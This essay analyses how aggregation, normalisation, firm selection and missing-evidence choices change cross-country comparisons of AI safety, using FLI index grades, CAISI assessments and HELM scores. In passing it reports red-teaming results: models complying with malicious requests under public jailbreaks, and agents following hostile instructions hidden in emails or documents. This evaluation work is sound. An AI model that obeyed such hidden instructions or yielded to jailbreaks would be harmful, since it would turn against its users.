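# How aggregation choices shape claims that one country's AI is safer than another's

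## How scores for firms become a claim about a country

Comparisons of AI safety between countries, most often the United States and China, start from scores for individual models or companies. An evaluator tests a model, or a panel grades a company's policies. An analyst then selects some of those scores, converts them to a common scale, weights and averages them, and presents the result as a country's score. Nobody measures a country's AI safety directly, so the reported gap between two countries depends partly on what their companies did and partly on how the analyst combined the scores.

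One widely reported set of company scores comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has long pressed for action on catastrophic AI risk. Twice a year, FLI asks a panel of outside experts to grade leading AI developers on their safety practices, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* reported that US companies had the best marks in the December 2025 edition and Chinese companies the lowest. Seven months later, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed among its key findings that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

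The newspaper had its facts right, at least at the two ends of the list. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic (2.67), OpenAI (2.31) and Google DeepMind (2.08) scored highest, and DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) scored lowest. In the middle, the Chinese firm Z.ai (1.12) fell between two American firms, xAI (1.17) and Meta (1.10). FLI itself separated the top three from the rest, and the scores are consistent with that division. The drop from third place to fourth is 2.08 − 1.17 = 0.91 points, while the bottom five firms span only 1.17 − 0.98 = 0.19 (own arithmetic from FLI's scores). Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, grouped the lower-scoring firms the same way, with Meta and xAI next to DeepSeek in the headline. Both reporters read the table correctly, though one wrote a story about countries and the other a story about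 a few leading firms.

### From one test to a sentence about a country

In mid-2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, 30 requests for help with malicious hacking. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that Z.ai publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of the requests, even when the testers combined them with a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. Getting from that result to a claim about China takes many decisions.

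The first is the choice of units. CAISI compares models and labels each one US or PRC according to its developer. FLI compares firms, so Z.ai's marks also reflect things no test of GLM-5.2 could detect, such as the lack of a public whistleblower policy.

The next step is to choose the indicators, which are the individual items measured, such as a benchmark result or a graded company policy. This choice can determine the outcome before any scores are averaged. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits over many steps, and it answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the US models tested. But none of the publicly available hijacking attacks, which hide hostile instructions in an email or document that the model reads, succeeded against it. An analyst who cares about hijacking would therefore form a different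 opinion of Z.ai than one who cares about biology. Companies also dispute the choice of indicators. The French developer Mistral, which finished last in July 2026, objected that FLI's approach penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

A refusal rate and a graded whistleblower policy come in different units, so the analyst has to normalise them, that is, convert them to a common scale. A popular method is min-max scaling, which gives the worst member of the compared group 0 and the best 1:

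scaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

If three firms' models refuse 94, 96 and 98 percent of harmful requests, min-max scaling converts those figures to 0, 0.5 and 1, so a difference of four percentage points spans the whole scale.

Then the analyst combines the indicators, which measure different things, into a single score called a composite index. The analyst assigns each indicator a weight, called its nominal weight, but the indicator's real influence can be quite different. If every firm scores the same on an indicator, that indicator can't affect the ranking, however large its nominal weight.

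To turn scores for firms into a claim about a country, someone has to combine them, but agencies sometimes skip this step in official statements. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST announced, under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind "U.S. models" in performance, cost, security and adoption. Although the comparison group is labelled by country, this is a claim about DeepSeek, and anyone who repeats it as a finding about Chinese AI is treating one firm as representative of all Chinese firms.

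### Two countries, three firms each

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many scores into one. The choice of rule can strongly affect how countries compare, as an invented example shows. Country A has three AI firms with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Country B's three firms score 55, 50 and 45.

| Aggregation rule | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted mean | 60 | 50 | A by 10 |
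| Median | 60 | 50 | A by 10 |
| Minimum | 30 | 45 | B by 15 |
| Usage-weighted mean | 48 | 50 | B by 2 |
| Unweighted mean without A's best firm | 45 | 50 | B by 5 |

Country A wins comfortably under an unweighted mean, which counts every firm equally. Under the minimum, which counts only each country's worst firm, B wins by a larger margin, even though the firms are the same. The two rules differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a high score can make up for a low one. (The term applies to indicators within a firm and, by extension, to firms within a country.) A's 90 fully offsets its 30 under the mean but has no effect under the minimum.

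A usage-weighted mean counts each firm in proportion to how much people use it. Suppose A's weakest firm has 60 percent of the country's users and the other two have 20 percent each. Then A scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 48. If B's firms share their market equally, B stays at 50 and moves ahead.

The last row of the table is a leave-one-out test, which recomputes a result with one firm removed to see how much it depended on that firm. Without the firm that scored 90, A's average drops from 60 to 45, below B's 50. The break-even weight is the weight one firm would need for the two national averages to be equal. If A's best firm has weight w and the other two, whose mean is 45, split the remainder evenly, the countries tie when 90w + 45(1 − w) = 50, so w = 5 ÷ 45, or about 0.11. An unweighted mean gives that firm 0.33. Anyone who thinks the firm deserves less than a ninth of the total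 weight should conclude that B is safer. Sensitivity analysis systematically varies the choices behind an index to find out how far the result moves and which choices move it.

The correct row of the table depends on what someone wants to know. A buyer who can pick any firm in the country has little reason to care about the minimum, and the mean is of little use to a regulator worried about a single catastrophic release.

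### What belongs to a country

The toy example assumes that each firm clearly belongs to one country. In practice, this depends on what is meant by the national ecosystem, which is the set of AI developers, models or uses that a comparison assigns to a country. The term can mean several things, and people shift between these meanings.

A country's AI usually means the firms based there. This definition is the easiest to apply, but some firms are hard to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. In its July 2026 findings, FLI calls Mistral "the top European AI company", which makes sense only if Google DeepMind counts as American. If it counted as British, Europe would have the third-best firm in the index as well as the worst.

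Which models people in a country use is a different question. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb is the clearest case. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none, so spending figures would miss this use. The food-delivery company DoorDash told the same investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families.

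When an American company such as Airbnb adapts a Qwen model for American customers and runs it on an American server, the model can be counted as Chinese because Alibaba developed it, or as American because of where it is used. Its safety in that use depends on both companies, so scores for Alibaba don't fully carry over. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that results might differ, especially on security and safeguards, if the model were tested through Z.ai's service or another host's. It also noted that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

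Finally, people sometimes mean the rules a country imposes. These rules are not part of an ecosystem in the sense above, but they affect the scores. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave both of the Chinese firms it covered a failing grade. It cautioned that the index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese firms relied less on governing themselves because China already had regulations for advanced AI. By December 2025, FLI's reviewers were praising Chinese firms for practices that domestic regulation requires. In 2026, FLI wrote that Z.ai's rating largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". A low score for a Chinese firm may therefore understate what the law makes it do, and a respectable score may be due more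 to the law than to the firm.

It is hard to say how much credit the rules deserve. An appendix to the 2026 index describes national rules that require Chinese providers to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. Official technical standards are nominally voluntary, but regulators refer to them when judging compliance, so firms tend to follow them. Yet according to the same appendix, no binding national regulation or standard explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, the extreme dangers from the most capable systems, which make up a large part of what FLI grades. FLI concedes that it is difficult to compare the two countries' firms fairly. American firms tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese firms tend to face draft laws and government standards not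 yet in force, and it isn't obvious which a company is more likely to honour.

A firm can score poorly on safety even where regulation is strong. FLI describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, but the French company Mistral came last.

### How FLI arrives at a score

The July 2026 edition covers nine firms, which FLI picked mainly for the capability of their models, with some attention to region. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Thirty-five are from the previous edition. The two new ones, both under current harms, cover how firms respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use of their systems.

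FLI's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from published documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They organized it by indicator in grading sheets, which also had notes on the relevant Chinese rules and, new in this edition, on American state laws. Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits then read the sheets and gave each firm one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They graded the firms against absolute standards, not against each other.

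The arithmetic after that is simple:

domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded that domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Reviewers do most of the aggregation before any arithmetic starts. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides privately how much a benchmark result should count against, say, a record of lawsuits. FLI has no normalisation formula either, so reviewers use their judgment to turn different kinds of evidence into a letter grade. An expert can notice that a policy is empty, where a formula would only record that it exists. But outsiders can't rerun the index with other indicator weights, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and the reviewers' weights aren't written down. The makeup of the panel therefore matters more. Axios pointed out that it includes several prominent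 researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, and FLI acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments.

Averaging by domain also gives reviewers unequal influence. Each reviewer controls 1/18 of a firm's overall score (1/3 of 1/6) through a domain graded by three people, but 1/42 through a domain graded by all seven.

These are the overall scores that the Future of Life Institute published:

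| Firm | Home | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, with a US parent | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

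FLI did not include the "Home" column or score any country. Its text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the C in its table fits the numbers better. Firms seem to get the highest grade whose point value their score reaches, and OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

That pattern matters for FLI's claim that the problem is global, which rested on one failing grade each from the United States, China and Europe. On the usual American scale a D- is worth 0.7 points, so xAI failed by 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05 (own arithmetic). Slightly higher marks from the panel would have left no American firm failing. The share of firms that failed also differs by region. It was one of five in the United States, if Google DeepMind counts as American, one of three in China, and the only firm in Europe. The top grades support the claim better. The best firm anywhere got a C+ against an absolute standard, which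 is a reason to call safety inadequate everywhere, even though the four highest scores belong to American-owned companies.

The newspaper's sentence about December ranked firms relative to one another. A Chinese firm no longer comes last, because FLI added Mistral, even though all three Chinese firms scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025.

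## Which firms and models are counted, and what happens to missing evidence

Mistral's arrival in the FLI index showed that a country's position can change because of who else is on the list. Anyone comparing countries has to decide which developers to include and whether to count companies, their best models, or every model they have released.

### Releases, firms and flagship models

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count that shows how much the unit matters. It covered 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those results were available by launch.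 SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the developer had presumably disclosed something, but no result for that particular model.

SemiAnalysis also gave figures by developer. The shares for each row are own arithmetic.

| Developer | Releases | With a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
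| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun) | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The overall figure gives every release equal weight, so the developers that release the most affect it most. Alibaba accounts for 238 of the 857 releases (28 percent), partly because SemiAnalysis counted each size of Alibaba's Qwen models separately. Developers often publish one model in several sizes so that people with cheaper hardware can run it. If a firm published a model in eight sizes and reported safety results only for the largest, it would score 12.5 percent when every release is counted, but 100 percent when only each firm's most capable model is counted. The Qwen sizes are a good reason to heed SemiAnalysis's warning against ranking firms by its figures.

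Counting firms instead of releases gives a much higher percentage from the same data. All four large companies have published at least one safety result, and so has at least one of the five start-ups, since they have 20 between them. So at least five of the nine developers (56 percent), and possibly all nine, have published one. A developer counts even if it has published a result for only one release, as Tencent has for one of its 133. Someone could truthfully write either that 3.6 percent of Chinese releases have a published safety result or that most leading Chinese developers have published one.

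For catastrophic risk, the flagship is probably the right model to count, because the most capable model can do the most damage. The Future of Life Institute's risk-assessment grades cover only each firm's current flagship. SemiAnalysis's totals don't separate flagships from smaller models, so we can't derive a flagship figure from them.

None of these numbers compares China with the United States. SemiAnalysis's nine developers are all Chinese, and China Economic Review reports no American equivalent. A fair American count would have to include every small and superseded model too. Comparing the Chinese 3.6 percent with the share of American flagships that have published safety tests would mix two units and probably exaggerate the gap.

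The same problem affects tests by outside bodies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes results that CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, released in July 2025 for 15 models from three firms. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four came from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. An average over models would give Alibaba 60 percent of the weight, while an average over firms would give it a third. CAICT rated nine of the 15 models as medium risk but anonymised most of its results, so outsiders can't calculate either average. Testing of this kind can therefore leave nothing that SemiAnalysis could have matched to a release.

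### How FLI chooses whom to grade

FLI starts with capability when choosing firms. For the July 2026 edition, it considered the April 11 rankings on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and whether firms were still investing in frontier models. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only firm FLI treats as European, so Europe's mean is Mistral's score of 0.33. If FLI counted Google DeepMind as European too, that mean would rise to (0.33 + 2.01) ÷ 2 = 1.17, putting Europe ahead of China's 0.74 instead of behind it (own arithmetic).

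The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made an exception to this rule for DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection and released V4 only after the cut-off. FLI kept DeepSeek for one more edition and presents this as recognition of its sustained investment in advanced research. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese mean would have been (0.88 + 0.87) ÷ 2 = 0.875 instead of 0.74, so the exception lowered China's average by 0.135.

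Six of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count have no FLI grade. One of them is Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 Thinking was, according to CAISI, the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Different measures of capability put different firms at the frontier, so the choice of measure affects which firms count as "the leading Chinese developers."

### How a new firm changed the Chinese average

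The Chinese firms' average score rose by about half between July 2025 and July 2026, but part of the rise came from a change in the sample. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded two Chinese firms, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI). It added Alibaba Cloud in December 2025. The means below are our own calculations.

| Edition | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Mean of all Chinese firms graded | Mean of Z.ai and DeepSeek only |
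|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.62 | 0.37 | not graded | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| December 2025 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.675 |

Over the full year, the mean score of all graded Chinese firms rose by 0.74 − 0.495 = 0.245. The two firms in both editions account for 0.675 − 0.495 = 0.18 of that. The other 0.065, roughly a quarter, comes from adding Alibaba, not from any firm improving. Alibaba's own score fell between December and July. In December, adding it lowered the Chinese mean by 0.03 because it scored below the other two firms. By July, DeepSeek's score had dropped so far that including Alibaba raised the mean.

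FLI graded the same five American firms, counting Google DeepMind as American, in July 2025 and a year later. Their average rose from 1.758 to 1.784. The gap between the countries therefore narrowed by 0.219 points if every graded firm is counted, but by only 0.154 if the comparison is limited to firms graded both times.

Even the 0.18 partly reflects changes in the panel and the indicators. Four reviewers served on both panels, while two left and three joined. FLI also went from 33 indicators to 37 and dropped two tests of how well models withstand attacks, one run on the Gray Swan Arena and one by Cisco. Dropping the tests could have helped DeepSeek, which FLI had urged in 2025 to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. But DeepSeek's grade for current harms still fell from D to D-, so other things outweighed any benefit.

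### Which models stand for a country

CAISI usually tests one Chinese developer at a time. Its 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It included no models from Google, Meta or xAI. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

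The models that represent each side also change from one finding to the next. On performance, NIST compared the best American model with DeepSeek's best, V3.1. On cost, it compared V3.1 with a single American model that performed similarly and cost 35 percent less. On security, it compared DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, with the American models as a group. NIST states each comparison openly, and using the most secure model favors DeepSeek. But a reader who remembers only "DeepSeek" and "the US" will miss that the models behind those names changed.

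One of the security figures was later attached to the wrong test. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 (models acting for a user through tools such as email) were on average 12 times more likely than frontier American models to fall for hijacking attacks. In a separate test of jailbreaking, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reported that DeepSeek models were twelve times more vulnerable to jailbreaking. The article was summarising a Stanford analysis, so the error may have started there. The jailbreaking results happen to give nearly the same ratio (94 ÷ 8 = 11.75). The article also omitted the words "most secure model", which showed that the figure described DeepSeek's best case.

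TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported jailbreak results of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models. If those ranges reflect differences between models, an analyst could report a ratio anywhere from about 8 (95 ÷ 12) to 20 (100 ÷ 5), depending on which model they chose to represent each country.

NIST's news list shows that CAISI has since evaluated more Chinese models, testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 2026. Models from three developers therefore represented China in a single year. Not all of these tests were about safety. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag in capability, which doesn't show how well the model's safeguards work.

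The hijacking comparison depends heavily on which Chinese model is used. R1-0528 gives the ratio of 12, while no public hijacking attack defeated GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out against it longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, so some American lead remains. CAISI evaluated the two Chinese models almost a year apart, and the attacks may well have differed, so the results don't show that Chinese models in general became harder to hijack.

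The American centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, ran only selected cyber evaluations of Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted the model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. They did not report on biology safeguards or hijacking, so K3 provides no evidence for or against Chinese models on those questions.

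A developer's record can also change from one release to the next. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which CAISI's September assessment described as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, and they designed the tests. The result still matters for anyone using FLI's score of 0.88 for Z.ai, because FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before Z.ai released either model.

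A comparison's result can also depend on whether it tests a model or a product. When CAISI compared safeguards in July 2026, it tested the American models as the public gets them, including the separate filters that some developers add. It ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add on its service. That is the right test for someone worried about attackers, who can also download the weights, but it may understate how safe the model is for ordinary customers of Z.ai's service.

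### What to do with a blank

Some of the evidence about the chosen firms and models will be missing. An analyst can drop the missing items, score them as zero, or impute them (fill them in with an estimate). In a hypothetical index of ten yes-or-no safety practices, a firm in country A answers every question and has six of the practices, so it scores 60 out of 100. A firm in country B has four, lacks two, and discloses nothing about the other four.

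| Treatment of the four blanks | Firm B's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 ÷ 6 = 67 | B by 7 |
| Score them as zero | 4 ÷ 10 = 40 | A by 20 |
| Assume half are in place | (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 60 | Tie |

Firm B's true score is between 40 and 80. It is ahead of firm A if it has at least three of the four practices it didn't report on, but no statistical method can determine whether it does without some evidence about what firms do in the areas they don't report on.

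CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 uses two of these treatments in one table. CAISI left the cell empty for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, because it had no result. On a second cyber benchmark, CAISI had DeepSeek's results for only some of the tasks, so it estimated the full score at 32 percent using item response theory, a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty. It labelled the number as imputed, which is good practice, but omitted the margin of error given for the other models' scores. UK AISI and CAISI handled the uncertainty better with Kimi K3. They estimated its overall cyber capability from one benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models.

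FLI has no rule for missing evidence, so its reviewers have to decide how to interpret it. To reduce the gaps, FLI surveys companies about matters that public documents rarely cover, such as the terms of whistleblowing policies and how a company uses its own models internally. For the July 2026 edition, four of the five American firms answered (all but xAI), as did one of the three Chinese firms (Z.ai). Mistral did not. The reviewers therefore had fuller evidence on a larger share of the American firms than of the Chinese ones. Not answering can also lower a firm's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

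The five firms that answered have the five highest overall scores. Firms with good practices have more reason to answer, so this pattern doesn't show that not answering lowers a firm's score. Z.ai answered and Alibaba didn't, but their scores were 0.01 points apart.

Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage extreme risks, are a clearer case. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published one. Yet in the safety frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Scoring a missing document as zero would have given all four an F. Perhaps some reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba credit for Chinese regulation, but FLI describes the regulatory background in the same words for DeepSeek, so that can't be the whole explanation. The difference in scores may also be tiny. If FLI rounds domain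 scores down to a letter, as it seems to do with overall scores, 0.70 would be a D- and 0.69 an F.

### DeepSeek fills in a blank

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy for managing risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu's fuller Chinese account, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), explains how DeepSeek will assign each new model a tier for each risk. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model is L1, and DeepSeek may release it once it passes the applicable safety assessments. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model is L2 and needs further risk analysis and stricter safeguards. A model that reaches the level of the best closed models is L3. An ethics committee of at least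 seven people must approve publishing the weights of any L2 or L3 model. DeepSeek says its tests of all models it plans to publish will run without the filters it uses on its own service.

This document alone could raise DeepSeek's FLI score. Suppose the reviewers gave it a D for safety frameworks, the grade xAI has for its published framework, and changed nothing else. A D is worth 1.0, and the domain makes up a sixth of the total, so DeepSeek would gain up to 1.0 ÷ 6 = 0.17 and reach 0.64. With a C-, which is Meta's grade and worth 1.7, it would gain up to 1.7 ÷ 6 = 0.28 and reach 0.75. That would be a D- overall, and no Chinese firm would be failing any more. The Chinese mean would go up by as much as 0.28 ÷ 3 = 0.09, more than it gained from the addition of Alibaba. (These are upper limits from own arithmetic, because an F can stand for any domain score below 0.7.)

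DeepSeek could get all of that without changing how it builds or tests anything. It may already have run these checks, in which case the policy only tells outsiders about them. Otherwise the policy is a promise, and Liu notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Because DeepSeek defines the tiers by comparison with other companies' models, a rival's release of a stronger open-weight model could move an unreleased DeepSeek model from L2 down to L1, where it would no longer need the committee's approval. A careful reviewer might mark the policy down for that, but it would still get full credit in an index that only records whether a policy exists.

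### The case for penalising silence

A good argument for scoring blanks as zero is that disclosure is itself a safety practice. Outsiders can check a published test, try to repeat it and point out what it missed. The Future of Life Institute made this argument about whistleblowing policies in 2025, noting that companies in safety-critical industries commonly publish them to allow outside scrutiny. Of the seven AI firms it graded then, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it did so only after the press reported on the policy's restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Scoring blanks as zero also discourages firms from hiding bad results, which would be their best strategy if analysts dropped missing items.

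I think this argument is right about accountability and much weaker about conduct.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A published result isn't necessarily a good one, and each of SemiAnalysis's 31 releases counts the same whether the model did well or badly. Chinese firms file some of their safety information with regulators instead of publishing it. Outsiders can't read those files, so they are no substitute for public scrutiny, but a missing public document doesn't show that nobody ran a test.

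An analyst can account for both points by scoring silence as zero on items about disclosure and reporting a range on items about conduct. In the invented example, if all ten practices concern conduct, firm B would get a range of 40 to 80. Firm A's 60 is in the middle of that range, so the data wouldn't show which firm is safer.

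## Putting different safety measures on one scale

After choosing the firms and dealing with the blanks, an analyst has a table of scores on different scales, such as refusal rates, attack success rates and letter grades. A plain average would mostly reflect whichever measure varies over the widest range. Normalisation puts the scores on a common scale, but every method discards some information from the original scores, and the choice of method can change how far apart two countries appear.

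### Four methods

People who build indices of countries' innovation or health care have dealt with this problem for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists nine methods of normalisation. Comparisons of AI models mostly need four, where x is a model's score on one test:

| Method | Formula | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | Relative sizes of the gaps on that test | The level of the scores and how widely they were spread |
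| z-score | (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation | Relative sizes of the gaps on that test | The level of the scores and how widely they were spread |
| Rank | Position of x from best to worst | The order | The size of every gap |
| Fixed threshold | 1 if x ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Whether the model reaches the level t | All differences among models that pass, and among models that fail |

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. The analyst first reverses the scale for measures where a lower number is better, such as attack success rates.

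*Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a more general form of min-max scaling, with a lower and an upper "goalpost" that don't have to be the worst and best scores in the group. If a test already runs from 0 to 1 and the goalposts are 0 and 1, scaling doesn't change the scores. So averaging such scores directly is also a kind of normalisation, with goalposts that stay the same when the group changes.

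### Six models and five tests

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a set of five tests from Stanford, is a good example because its scores all run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. HarmBench consists of harmful requests and is the hardest of the five. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that can reveal social bias. Anthropic Red Team reuses prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous ("How can I kill a docker process?"), so a model loses points for refusing too much as well as too little. Two other language models grade the answers, except on BBQ, where a program checks for an exact match.

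The Future of Life Institute collected these results in November 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
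| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

HELM had no results for the models from Z.ai and Alibaba, so R1 is the whole Chinese side. The five American models, counting Google DeepMind's as American, average 0.922 and R1 averages 0.866, a gap of 0.056, or about five and a half points out of 100. (All averages across models and all rescaled scores in this section are own arithmetic.)

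Min-max scaling of each test across the six models gives a different picture. On HarmBench the lowest score is 0.40 and the highest 0.98, so R1 gets (0.47 − 0.40) ÷ (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.12. Doing the same for every cell gives:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
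| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| R1 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Grok-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The American mean is now 0.564 and R1's score is 0.307. The models are in the same order as before, but the gap between the countries has grown nearly fivefold, from 0.056 to 0.257.

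To see why, take the gap on each test separately. Min-max scaling divides it by the test's range, meaning the distance between the best and the worst model:

| Test | Range | US mean minus R1 | Same gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.58 | 0.252 | 0.43 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.08 | −0.004 | −0.05 |
| BBQ | 0.06 | −0.012 | −0.20 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.04 | 0.022 | 0.55 |
| XSTest | 0.04 | 0.022 | 0.55 |
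| Average | | 0.056 | 0.257 |

Before scaling, nearly all of the American lead comes from HarmBench, where R1 does much worse than the average American model. After scaling, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest each contribute more than HarmBench does, although R1 trails by only about two points on each. An extra 0.01 on XSTest now raises a model's average by as much as an extra 0.145 on HarmBench. XSTest counts about fourteen times as much because the models' scores on it were close together, not because the analyst chose that weight.

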